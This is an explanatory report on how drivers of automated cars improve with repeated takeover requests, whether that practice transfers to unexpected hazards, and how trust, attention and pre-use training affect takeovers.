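T(n) is the time for the *n*th takeover and T1 is the time for the first. T∞ is the time the driver would approach with unlimited practice, and *b* sets how quickly the driver approaches it. Practice can shorten the takeover time by at most T1 − T∞.

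Suppose a driver takes 3.7 seconds at the first takeover and can never get below 2.2 seconds. With *b* = 1.585, the formula gives 2.7 seconds at the second takeover, about 2.5 at the third and 2.3 at the fifth. This value of *b* cuts the excess over 2.2 seconds to a third with each doubling of *n*, from 1.5 seconds at the first takeover to 0.5 at the second and about 0.17 at the fourth. By the fifth, the driver has made more than 90% of the possible improvement. These illustrative numbers make the second takeover one second faster than the first, to match the average from Zhang and colleagues, but they are not fitted to data.

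Other curves match that average equally well. The first row of the table below is the example above, and the second uses a lower limit of 1.7 seconds with *b* = 1. The third uses Gold's logarithm, set to pass through 2.7 seconds at the second takeover.

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, limit 2.2 s | 3.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.5 s | 2.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Power law, limit 1.7 s | 3.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
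| Logarithm | 3.1 s | 2.7 s | 2.5 s | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |

The three curves are almost identical at the third takeover but differ by about 0.4 seconds at the tenth. If the first curve is correct, drivers would get nearly all the benefit of practice from a few takeovers, whereas if either of the others is correct, they would still be improving noticeably after five.

The logarithmic curve cannot describe takeover times over the long run because it has no lower limit. Starting from 2.7 seconds at the second takeover, the predicted time falls to zero at about the 226th. A commuter who took over twice every working day would reach that point in less than six months. The power law avoids this problem, but estimating its T∞ requires data from drivers who have almost stopped improving.

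### What it would take to fit a curve

The formula has three unknowns, so data from a first and second takeover cannot determine it. Even a third would help little unless the experiment were large. The final model's predictions of individual takeover times in Gold's work were typically off by about 0.8 seconds. With that much scatter, an average over 50 drivers has a standard error of about 0.11 seconds, which is as large as the gap between the curves at the third takeover. Following the same people through ten or more takeovers would be more informative because researchers could separate lasting differences between drivers from the effect of practice. When Gold allowed for such differences in an earlier version of the model, the explained share of the variation in takeover time rose from 35% to 57%. But Gold had fewer than four takeovers per driver on average, too few to draw a separate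 curve for each person.

Separate curves for each driver are important because an average can suggest gradual learning that no driver experienced. For example, four drivers might each take four seconds per takeover until they suddenly understand what to do, and two seconds from then on. If they improve at the second, third, fourth and fifth takeovers respectively, the average falls steadily from four seconds to two. The useful question would be what caused each driver's sudden improvement, and the average curve would not help answer it.

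The count also has to start with the driver's first request, even if it came during practice. In the road experiment in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, drivers completed two laps of a ring road with two measured requests in each. Every lap began with a minute of practice to familiarise them with the automation and the request. If each practice included one request, the four measured takeovers were the driver's second, third, fifth and sixth. Numbering them from one to four would leave out the first takeover, where improvement is probably fastest, and misplace the others.

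Researchers would also need to know what each driver was doing when the request came, because a driver who happens to be watching the road at the fifth request may respond quickly without having learned anything. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023) describes a suitable design in which 30 people each received four requests on public roads. The analysis related their responses to where they were looking at the time and how many requests they had already received. To fit a curve for takeover quality as well as time, researchers would also have to record mirror checks and distances to other vehicles, and count the drivers who failed to respond.

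The formula would still leave out the time between requests, so it would treat ten takeovers in an hour the same as ten in a year. The drivers in Germany improved from day to day but not measurably within a ride, and no curve that depends only on the number of requests would predict that. To find out whether the interval matters, experimenters would have to give different groups the same number of takeovers at different intervals, including intervals as long as those drivers would face on the road.

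## Whether practice carries over to an unfamiliar or unexpected takeover

A driver who has answered five takeover requests in an hour may respond faster to the sixth because they have become better at taking over, or just because they expect it. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with an experiment that keeps repeating the same request. Only the improvement in skill would help when a request is unexpected or the hazard is unfamiliar.

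### Separating skill from expectation

Experimenters can separate skill from expectation by changing something after the practice and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Suppose one group of drivers takes over five times, always because of a stationary wreck. A second group rides in the same car for the same length of time without any takeover requests. Both groups then face the same final event. The table shows the advantage the practised group should have, depending on what its members have learned.

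| Final event | They learned only to expect requests | They learned the signal and the controls | They learned to read hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wreck, after a long quiet drive | Little or none | They start sooner | They choose better |
| A new hazard with a request, soon after practice | They start sooner | They start sooner | They choose better |
| A hazard without a request | They may watch the road more | Little or none | They choose better once they notice it |

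Changing only the timing of a request could remove much of the apparent learning. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request. But people in a simulator may still expect trouble after a long quiet drive. Researchers could instead give both groups an unrelated surprise just before the final event, so that both are equally suspicious. Any remaining difference between the groups would then be unlikely to come from expectancy.

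The test needs many drivers because each can be surprised only once. If takeover times vary between people by about 0.8 seconds, which is the typical error in Gold's predictions, an experiment needs about 40 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-second advantage. Detecting a 0.3-second advantage takes about 110 per group. Researchers would also have to measure takeover quality to see whether practised drivers choose better.

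### Repeated emergency braking

Researchers studying manual driving have the same problem when they make the car ahead brake hard several times in one session. *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking performance* (Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström, 2010) splits the driver's response into the period up to lifting the foot off the accelerator and the foot's movement from there to the brake.

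Repetition greatly shortened the first part but had no effect on the second, so practice did not make the drivers move their feet faster. They may have learned to recognise sooner that the gap was closing, or been ready to brake before anything happened. The timings cannot distinguish between these explanations, since both would make drivers release the accelerator earlier.

The lack of improvement in foot movement may not apply to takeovers. Someone driving manually has a foot on the pedals and has moved it to the brake thousands of times. A driver who has been watching a film may have both feet on the floor and a tablet in hand, which leaves much more room to improve.

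In the same experiment, Engström and colleagues found that drivers who were mentally busy with a memory task released the accelerator 178 milliseconds later, and that this delay did not detectably change as drivers repeated the scenario. They concluded that findings about mental load from repeated trials may also hold for unexpected events on real roads. However, an experiment can easily miss such a change.

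In a later experiment, in which the car ahead braked unexpectedly, mental load had no effect on drivers' braking. One proposed explanation is that mental load interferes with deliberate actions but not with automatic ones, such as braking when the car ahead suddenly looms larger. If so, a driver who is watching for the brake lights in the fifth trial may be responding differently from one who was surprised in the first. Practising the deliberate response would then do little to improve the automatic one.

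Repetition can also distort tests of warnings. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, examined a system that alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle in front. How much the warning changed response times depended strongly on whether drivers had been through the event before and how closely they were following. A takeover request is similar, since it may tell drivers to act before they have seen why. The average response time over several requests in a laboratory may therefore poorly predict how well the same tone works the first time a driver needs it.

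### A request followed by a silent failure

The vehicle inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden tested drivers with a hazard that appeared without a takeover request. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes how 49 people with no experience of highly automated cars rode around a test track for 40 minutes while reading, answering emails or doing something else of their choice. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick behind a partition.

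After several uneventful laps, each person received a takeover request. For some it was a false alarm with no apparent cause, while for the others the display listed a sensor malfunction as the reason. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

On average, the drivers had their hands on the wheel 5.1 seconds after the request. When the car drifted, none took control safely and in time. Six took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the other lane, and 40 took over too late or did not react at all. Most did not recognise the gradual drift as dangerous.

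The earlier request made people more watchful. Before it, they spent 35% of the time looking at the traffic or the parts of the car that matter for control. After a false alarm, the share rose to about 44%, and an explained request had a similar effect. But they still looked elsewhere more than half the time, and they had learned nothing from the request about looking for a slow drift.

It is unclear how much the request helped with the drift, because everyone had received one and DEKRA does not give separate results for the false alarm and the explained request. But the benefit cannot have been large. Only six of the 46 people with a reported outcome (13%) avoided leaving the lane completely, so the earlier request raised the success rate in this sample by at most 13 percentage points. This does not prove that practice fails to transfer, since a slow drift may be so hard to notice while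 reading that no amount of practice with requests would help.

The drift itself also raised the share of time spent monitoring to 54%. A silent failure may therefore prepare drivers for another silent failure better than a request does. In an earlier test by the same two organisations, each of the 36 participants experienced three unannounced failures and a false alarm. That test could have shown whether drivers improve in this way, but the published summaries instead compare people watching the road with people doing a task on a tablet. According to TU Dresden (2022), both groups took over successfully after the false alarm, but when the car gave no warning in a critical situation, the tablet group succeeded only about half as often as the group watching the road. DEKRA's *Automated driving* adds that taking over was sometimes very difficult even for those without another task.

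Other research also indicates that a takeover request matters a great deal. In test-track work for a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Pipkorn (2020) found that drivers resumed control safely when the car prompted them, but hazards that came without a prompt remained a problem. In one scenario, the car ahead swerved around a garbage bag, leaving it in the participant's path. The German accident insurer DGUV concluded from a pooled analysis and a simulator experiment that activities other than driving do the most harm when drivers must recognise for themselves that they need to take over.

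A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, so drivers who have only responded to requests have had no practice at noticing problems themselves. Their faster responses to the tone are weak evidence of what they would do without it.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Aviation researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly, partly because airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers. In a 2013 experiment, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies took unfamiliar forms.

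The correct responses had not changed, and the pilots had just shown they could carry them out. They had difficulty recognising which emergency they faced. Geven argued that people have to learn this skill and that standard drills do not let them practise it. Casner pointed out that people in such drills usually know what is coming and when.

Surprise can also stop pilots from following a procedure that was just explained to them. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots were briefed on how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. When a stall took them by surprise, fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

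These results do not show how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from imperfect skill. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* tested the same 20 pilots on an expected and an unexpected stall, so differences in ability between people could not explain a drop in performance. The researchers later cited this work as evidence that skills from predictable training may not carry over to a real emergency.

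### Training with varied failures

Some of the same researchers then tested whether less predictable practice would produce a more durable skill. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. If one engine loses power, the other makes the aircraft turn and roll to one side. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces on the wings and tail, but below about 80 knots these surfaces are too weak.

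All the pilots practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten of them knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same few runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and received an explanation after the first run of each pair. The type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing for this second group.

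In the main test, one engine began to lose power slowly as the aircraft accelerated along the runway, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures, but never together, and nobody had shown them how to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the 70-point difference is wide, about 27 to 86 points, but even the lower end would be a substantial benefit.

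The pilots who did better in the test had generally taken longer to identify the failures during practice. Anyone judging the two methods by practice results alone would have preferred the predictable one. The same error could occur in takeover experiments that measure learning by how fast drivers respond to the fifth version of the same event.

Response times in the final test did not show the benefit of varied practice either. Pilots with varied practice took 22.0 seconds on average to report the engine failure, and the others took 20.5. The varied group's advantage came afterwards, when its pilots used less power as they slowed for landing and made better use of the difference in thrust between the engines. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

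Before the main test, both groups had faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that showed too low a speed. This made them similarly alert to further trouble, so expectancy is unlikely to explain the nine landings. The two groups handled the faulty indicator about equally well, which suggests that varied practice had taught pilots how this aircraft behaves with uneven thrust but had not made them better at dealing with surprises in general. A test of 20 people could have missed a small general benefit.

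The researchers made the practice both less predictable and more varied, so it is unclear which change helped. They also tested the pilots soon after practice, so their results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

Some evidence suggests broader transfer. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which crews learned to manage the brief confusion that follows a startle. Trained crews did equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude emergency, which the researcher, Gillen, took to mean that the training was broadly effective. A method for coping with any startling event could carry over further than practice with one kind of failure. But equal scores in two scenarios are not strong evidence of this, because one scenario may have been easier. In the high-altitude scenario, success depended most on identifying the problem.

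### Where the comparison with drivers fails

Drivers have far less time than these pilots did. The pilots took about 20 seconds to report an engine failure and around two minutes to identify the faulty airspeed indicator, whereas researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for takeovers. Varied practice may have helped the pilots reason through a new problem, but a driver seven seconds from a wreck has little time to reason. Varied practice would therefore be of little use to drivers unless it helped them recognize the problem almost immediately.

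The pilots in the Dutch experiment were also flying by hand when the failures began. They did not have to put anything down or find the controls, so their results cannot show whether practice at returning from another activity carries over.

Drivers, however, have much more everyday experience than pilots of the hazards they may face. Most airline pilots rarely lose an engine outside a simulator, but anyone who drives manually often deals with stopped cars and sudden lane changes. Even a hazard that has never led a driver to take over before may be familiar from ordinary driving. Practice might therefore transfer better in cars than in aircraft, if drivers can spot the hazard soon after looking up. The slow drift on the test track was less familiar, because people who are steering a car themselves do not usually have to watch for it to drift on its own.

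Pilots also get explanations of their mistakes. Both groups in the Dutch experiment learned what had failed and how to respond, and differed only in when they were told. But a driver who changes lanes during a takeover without checking the blind spot may not be told of the mistake if the lane happens to be empty, and may conclude that the takeover went well.

### Which parts of a takeover carry over

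Practice at finding the wheel and pedals should carry over to most other takeovers in the same car, because the driver has to put down the phone and get into position whether the reason is a wreck or a motorway exit. This is an inference from the similarity of the movements, not a finding from an experiment that measured them separately before and after the hazard changed.

Recognising the signal should carry over too. People who have heard the tone before do not have to work out what it means, even if the hazard is new to them. But this does not help with a silent failure like the drift on the test track, and it may help less in another car with a different sound or display.

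It is much more doubtful that practice helps drivers understand a new hazard and choose the right response. The 747 pilots had trouble with this despite their regular training, and in the Dutch experiment the improvement came from practice with failures that varied. Ordinary use of an automated car may offer little such practice. A commuter whose car hands over at the same exit every morning knows what is coming and what to do, as did the pilots who repeated the same few runs and then mostly failed to land on the runway.

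## How trust and attention change with repeated use

People who ride in an automated car several times come to trust it more and look at the road less. It is less clear whether they also get better at taking over. Repeated use makes the takeover signal and the controls familiar, but it also encourages drivers to pick up a phone or a book, so they may be more practised but less attentive when the next request comes.

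### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the automation switched on or reading while it drives. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A driver may trust the car but drive manually because the trip is too short to bother with the system, or distrust it but rely on it while answering an urgent message.

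Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trusting the system more than its abilities justify, and distrust is trusting it less than they justify. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

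A driver can also have about the right amount of trust overall but trust the car at the wrong moments. For example, a driver may trust a car as much in heavy rain as in sunshine, although its sensors work much worse in rain. Lee and See say that such trust lacks specificity because it does not change with what the system can do in different situations or functions. This matters for takeovers because a driver needs to look up when the car is near its limits, and a general sense that the car is fairly reliable does not help the driver recognize those moments.

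Familiarity is different from trust. A driver who is familiar with a car knows how it sounds, when it changes lanes and what its displays mean, but may also have learned reasons to distrust it. Training before first use can lower trust. Liking a system is also different from trusting it, because people can enjoy the comfort of an automated car without being sure that it will cope with roadworks.

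### Six drives on six days

In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) had 31 people drive a BMW simulator on six different days. The simulated Level 3 car travelled at up to 130 km/h on a motorway and overtook slower vehicles by itself. It requested a takeover before exits, junctions, roadworks, heavy rain and stretches with poor lane markings. Drivers had 15 seconds to respond, and the car made a safe stop if they did not. They could switch the system on and off as they liked and bring anything they wanted to read or eat. The researchers left out very critical situations to imitate everyday use.

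Four of the drives took about half an hour. The third and fifth drives were much longer and more monotonous because the researchers used them to study fatigue, so the analysis of changes over time excludes them. The table shows what drivers did while the system was on.

| Share of automated driving time | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 4 | Session 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something other than driving | 68% | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
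| Doing something that occupied the hands | 32% | 40% | 59% | 63% |
| Looking at the road ahead | 30% | 20–30% | 20% | 20% |

Tasks that occupied the hands nearly doubled, but average agreement with "I trust the system" rose by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale between the first and last sessions, with a peak in the fourth. Drivers' answers about trust also became more alike, perhaps because the most sceptical drivers came to trust the system more. Enjoyment peaked earlier, in the second session.

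The share of time that drivers had the system switched on also did not change detectably. It was about 90% overall, so it had little room to rise. Most of the change in reliance appeared in what drivers did with their eyes and hands, and a researcher who recorded only trust ratings and system use would have missed it.

Metz and colleagues suggest that growing trust led drivers to look away more, but acknowledge that the causal relation is unclear. Drivers might have looked away more even if their trust had stayed the same, because they may have learned in the first session how much free time they would have and brought something better to do next time. The long, dull third session would have given them another reason to bring something better to the fourth.

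The drivers looked at the road about five percentage points more of the time while the car was overtaking than while it stayed in its lane, and this difference persisted as their overall attention fell. Their trust apparently had some of the specificity that Lee and See recommend, at least for a visibly more complicated manoeuvre. Drivers get no such visible cue when the car approaches faded lane markings.

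Other research also indicates that a first ride is a poor guide to later ones. Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary (2021), in *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles*, tested people twice and found that they became more relaxed and spent more time looking away from the road. Metz, Wörle and colleagues, in *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, summarise three studies of repeated use from the European project L3Pilot, which used a simulator, a car with a hidden human driver and an automated car on the road. Overall, drivers got used to the systems, came to trust them and liked them.

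Attention also fell in everyday use of partial automation, which requires drivers to watch the road throughout. In the month-long trial with a Tesla, Mueller and colleagues found that the drivers who had learned to answer the car's reminders faster also did more side tasks and looked away more as the weeks went on, so they triggered more first reminders. There were 16 lockouts in total.

### Why takeovers did not improve

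The simulator drivers' six drives included 20 planned takeovers, 14 of them in the four shorter sessions. Despite this practice, Metz and colleagues found no steady improvement in how quickly or how well the drivers responded to takeover requests.

In every session, drivers on average looked at the road within one second of the request. They put their hands on the wheel after two to three seconds and switched to manual driving after three to four. They were slowest to do both in the second session, but the change over the sessions was statistically significant only for the switch to manual driving. Someone who had tested only two sessions might have concluded that experience makes drivers slower.

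Experts also rated videos of the takeovers on a ten-point scale. Depending on the session, they judged 31% to 42% of takeovers to be perfect or good, and 56% to 69% to contain driving errors. Typical errors were jerky steering, crossing a lane marking, leaving too little room at the side and forgetting the indicator. The first session had the highest share of good takeovers and the second had the lowest, but the change in average ratings was not significant. The only takeover the experts rated as critical happened in the first session.

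This is far from what research on repeated requests would predict. On average, a driver had done about two takeovers during the first session and about 18 during the last, roughly three doublings. According to Gold's equation, takeover time should have fallen by about 1.2 seconds.

Part of the difference could be explained by drivers spending more of their time on tasks that occupied their hands, a share that rose by 31 percentage points. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, a handheld device delayed takeovers by 1.33 seconds, so this rise would be expected to add about 0.4 seconds (0.31 × 1.33) to the average takeover. That would cancel about a third of the predicted gain. The estimate is rough because a driver holding a sandwich may respond faster than one holding a tablet, and because the delay depends on what drivers were doing at the moment of the request, which their overall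 share of time may not reflect.

The generous time budget probably explains more. Gold's drivers had about seven seconds to avoid a wreck ahead, whereas these drivers had 15 seconds and an easy task. They rated only seven of 433 takeover situations as dangerous. Metz and colleagues suggest that drivers may have had too few takeover requests to adapt, or that the situation largely determined when and how they responded, leaving little room for change.

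The drivers learned to use the navigation system's advance announcements of exits and junctions, and often took control before the takeover request came. From the second session on, they rated these early takeovers as less critical than those that followed a request. The takeover times and expert ratings did not include early takeovers, so they left out some of the best-prepared ones.

Growing trust does not seem to determine how drivers' responses to takeover requests will change. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) used the same six-session design with 61 drivers, some with a Level 3 system and others with a Level 4 system, which can stop safely without the driver. Drivers' opinions and attention changed in much the same way with both systems, but whether their reactions to requests changed over the sessions depended strongly on the level of automation. What drivers have to do in each system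 must therefore also affect how their takeovers develop.

Drivers who pay less attention in ordinary use may still respond just as well in an emergency. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research organisation, found that drivers' adaptation to driver assistance did not impair their emergency responses. This result may not extend to someone who has been reading for half an hour in a Level 3 car, because drivers using assistance remain responsible for watching the road and so have less distraction to recover from.

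### How takeovers and malfunctions affect trust

Trust rises within a single drive if nothing goes wrong. In two simulator experiments reported in *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) repeatedly paused the drive and asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Among those who experienced no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh overtaking manoeuvre.

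All participants received a takeover request after the second manoeuvre. Half also experienced a malfunction later, in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The second experiment, with 47 people, had malfunctions but no takeover requests. Before driving, some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. During practice, they also experienced a malfunction and the resulting safe stop. The table gives average trust around each event.

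| Event | Before | Just after | After the next overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request, first experiment | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Unexplained malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Unexplained malfunction, second experiment | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction explained beforehand, second experiment | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

A takeover request lowered trust slightly and an unexplained malfunction lowered it more, but in both cases trust recovered after one uneventful manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, people who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. This fits the prediction that drivers become wary after a failure and then relax as the car works reliably again, although the recovery here took minutes.

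The questionnaire may explain part of the drop in ratings after the malfunction, because participants answered seven questions at that point instead of the usual five. In the first experiment, ratings also fell slightly in the group that had no malfunction, from 5.33 to 5.22. But that drop of 0.11 is much smaller than the drop of 0.63 among participants whose car had stopped.

The quick recovery may have been reasonable. The car brought itself to a stop without any action from the driver, so participants learned that it could fail safely. Kraus and colleagues suggest that a harmless malfunction could raise trust in the long run by removing uncertainty. The experiments provide little evidence about failures that the driver has to resolve. Metz and colleagues cite a 2015 simulator experiment by Gold, Körber and others in which people who had been through crashes or other dangerous situations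 reported lower trust, so the severity of an event probably matters.

Average trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47 after a second takeover request near the end of the first experiment, and to 5.27 at the final measurement, after the car had resumed driving. Kraus and colleagues interpret this as a more lasting loss. However, the final questionnaire was again the longer version, and trust might have recovered if the experiment had continued for a few more kilometres.

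The explanation given in advance did not significantly reduce people's trust in the car before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 among those who received it and 5.33 among those who did not. The informed group's trust hardly changed when the malfunction occurred. The researchers combined the explanation with a demonstration, so this could be because people understood the cause or because they had already seen the car stop safely. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

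Stable trust does not prove good calibration either. The informed drivers ended up trusting the car about as much as the other drivers did, and a questionnaire cannot show whether they looked up when a white truck was ahead. To find that out, researchers would have to record where drivers looked and compare their attention near a known hazard with their attention elsewhere.

Kraus and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler found that introductory information about an automated car's trustworthiness affected both how much drivers later trusted it and how much they relied on it. Two drivers with the same car and the same number of trips may therefore watch it more or less closely depending on what a salesperson told them.

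### Knowing a limit without expecting it

A driver can know that a system has a limit and still not expect to encounter it. For example, in a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers did not act even though they had received instructions about the automation and were looking at the hazard. Reminders to keep watching the road would not have helped these drivers, because they were already watching it.

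The drivers may have been waiting for the car to respond. If a car has braked for every obstacle so far, a driver who sees another one has good reason to expect it to brake again. The driver will realise that something is wrong only after the usual moment for braking has passed, which leaves less time to act.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h normally starts braking 3.5 seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle, when the vehicle is 97 metres away. This time it does not brake. A driver who recognises the failure immediately and takes 1.25 seconds to brake has about 63 metres left. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop, so it avoids the collision. A driver who waits one more second to be sure has only 35 metres left and hits the stopped vehicle. These numbers are illustrative, but a brief and natural doubt can cause a crash even if the driver is watching and reacts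 at normal speed.

The students in the early radar experiment were also slow to find the first conflict that the computer aid missed, despite Thackray and Touchstone's warning. In both cases, people had accurate general knowledge but did not respond promptly when the failure came.

Drivers may not notice this weakness in themselves. In 2025, researchers at Macquarie University found that drivers overrate their own readiness to take over. Such drivers could judge the car realistically and still rely on it too much, because they expect to be able to take over in time. Trust calibration covers only the driver's view of the system, but a safe decision to look away also depends on how well drivers judge themselves.

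People who are inclined to trust automation are not clearly worse at monitoring it. Lee and See describe an experiment that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation was consistently reliable, people with a high tendency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with a low tendency detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This explanation needs further research, but the result is a reason not to treat a high score on a trust questionnaire as a sign of an unsafe driver.

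### Why experience cannot calibrate trust to rare failures

A driver who learns only from experience has no way to tell a car that never fails from one that rarely does. Suppose that a car has the same probability *p* of failing on every trip and that the trips are independent. The probability of *n* trips without a failure is:

Probability of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a run of *n* good trips would be even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

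Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trips without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/300, or one failure in 100 trips. At that rate, the chance of 300 good trips in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A commuter who makes two trips every working day would need about seven months to collect this evidence, which would only just rule out a failure rate of one in 100.

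The next table shows how slowly the bound falls. The last two columns give the chance that a driver has experienced no failures if the true rate is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | about 1 in 33 | 37% | 90% |
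| 300 | about 1 in 100 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 333 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

If a car fails once in 1,000 trips, about three-quarters of drivers will have had no failures after 300 trips. Their experience is the same as that of drivers whose car never fails, so it gives them no reason to trust their car less. A driver would need 30,000 trips without a failure, or 60 years of commuting, to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000.

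Trust levels off long before drivers have this much evidence. In the six-session experiment, drivers' attention to the road stopped falling after the fourth session. By the end of the sixth, they had experienced about 20 situations that the system could not handle, and it had recognised every one. With 20 successes, the exact upper bound on the rate of missed limits is 14%, so the drivers' own experience could not rule out that the system would miss one limit in seven.

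One failure in 300 trips should change a driver's estimate of how often the car fails only modestly. A driver who has had one can put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for a driver who has had none. Drivers who quickly regain their trust after one malfunction are therefore not necessarily misjudging how often the car fails. But how closely they should watch the car also depends on how bad a failure would be, and they can't learn that from a harmless stop at the roadside.

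The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all trips are alike. A commuter who drives the same route in dry weather for seven months learns little about how the car copes with snow or unfamiliar roadworks. A software update may change the system and make earlier trips less relevant. The calculation also assumes that the driver notices failures. Someone reading a book may not see the car drift briefly towards the next lane and recover, and will count the trip as a good one. As drivers look away more, their record of the car's performance becomes less reliable.

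Drivers can get better information from people who have observed more trips or know how the system works. A manufacturer with 10,000 cars, each making two trips a day, can collect data from 300 trips in less than half an hour on average, and can also find out when failures happened. Lee and See distinguish between trust based on a system's past performance and trust based on its process, meaning how it works and whether that suits the situation. A record without failures is mainly evidence of performance. A driver who knows that reflections from white trucks can confuse the sensors has a reason to look up when one is ahead, even if the car has never failed.

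## What training before first use achieves

A warning that white trucks can confuse the sensors is one example of what a driver can learn before using an automated car. Training can supply four different things:

- Facts about the system, such as where it works and who has to watch the road.
- A description of the takeover request, including what it sounds like and how long the driver has to respond.
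- A felt takeover, in which the driver hears the request and takes the controls, usually in a simulator or a virtual-reality headset.
- Practice in scanning the road, so that the driver checks the mirrors and the traffic before steering or braking.

Each of these kinds of training tends to make the first takeover faster. The evidence that training makes the takeover safer is weaker and comes mostly from tests on the same day as the training.

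### Facts about the system

An owner's manual mostly supplies facts. Drivers do not benefit from training they don't use (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026), and even those who read a manual carefully may gain little from it.

Roberts and Ebadi (2020), in *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, studied training for drivers of Level 2 cars, who must notice for themselves when the system is reaching a limit. They divided 36 people, mostly in their early twenties, into three groups. One group read the relevant parts of a real owner's manual and knew that a multiple-choice test would follow. Another worked through an interactive slide presentation about the system's limits. The third, a placebo group, learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors.

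The interactive presentation contained 14 traffic scenes from the driver's point of view, each made up of seven snapshots shown for two seconds each. Half the scenes included something the system might not handle, such as a sharp curve, worn lane markings or roadworks. Participants clicked a button when they thought the driver should take over. Those who missed a system limit got an explanation and tried again, and those who clicked correctly had to give the reason.

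Everyone then drove in a simulator through seven situations that required a takeover and three that did not. On average, 92% of the interactive group took control in time, compared with 27% of the manual group and 24% of the placebo group. The manual group had just answered questions about the limits, so they probably knew the facts. They may have failed to recognise the limits while driving, or expected the car to handle the situation.

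The size of the difference is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator drives used the same types of scene as the interactive training. One scene, an oversized truck sticking out into the driver's lane, was nearly identical in both. The feedback had also taught the interactive group which scenes the researchers thought required a takeover, while the other groups had to guess. A driver who left the system on at a green light but watched for pedestrians would presumably have counted as a failure. The researchers did not measure how well people drove after switching the system off.

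Interactive material may also improve people's understanding. Roberts and Ebadi cite a 2019 experiment by Forster and colleagues in which drivers understood a lane-keeping system more accurately after an interactive tutorial than after reading the owner's manual. The manual was apparently of some use too, since the paper's title credits both methods with helping people form a mental model.

### Reading about a request and feeling one

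Drivers of a Level 3 car can prepare for takeover requests by reading about them or by responding to one. *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems, 2017) compared these methods in a driving simulator. One group had no preparation, one received a description of the request, one experienced a request, and one had both. All the drivers then went through two takeover situations.

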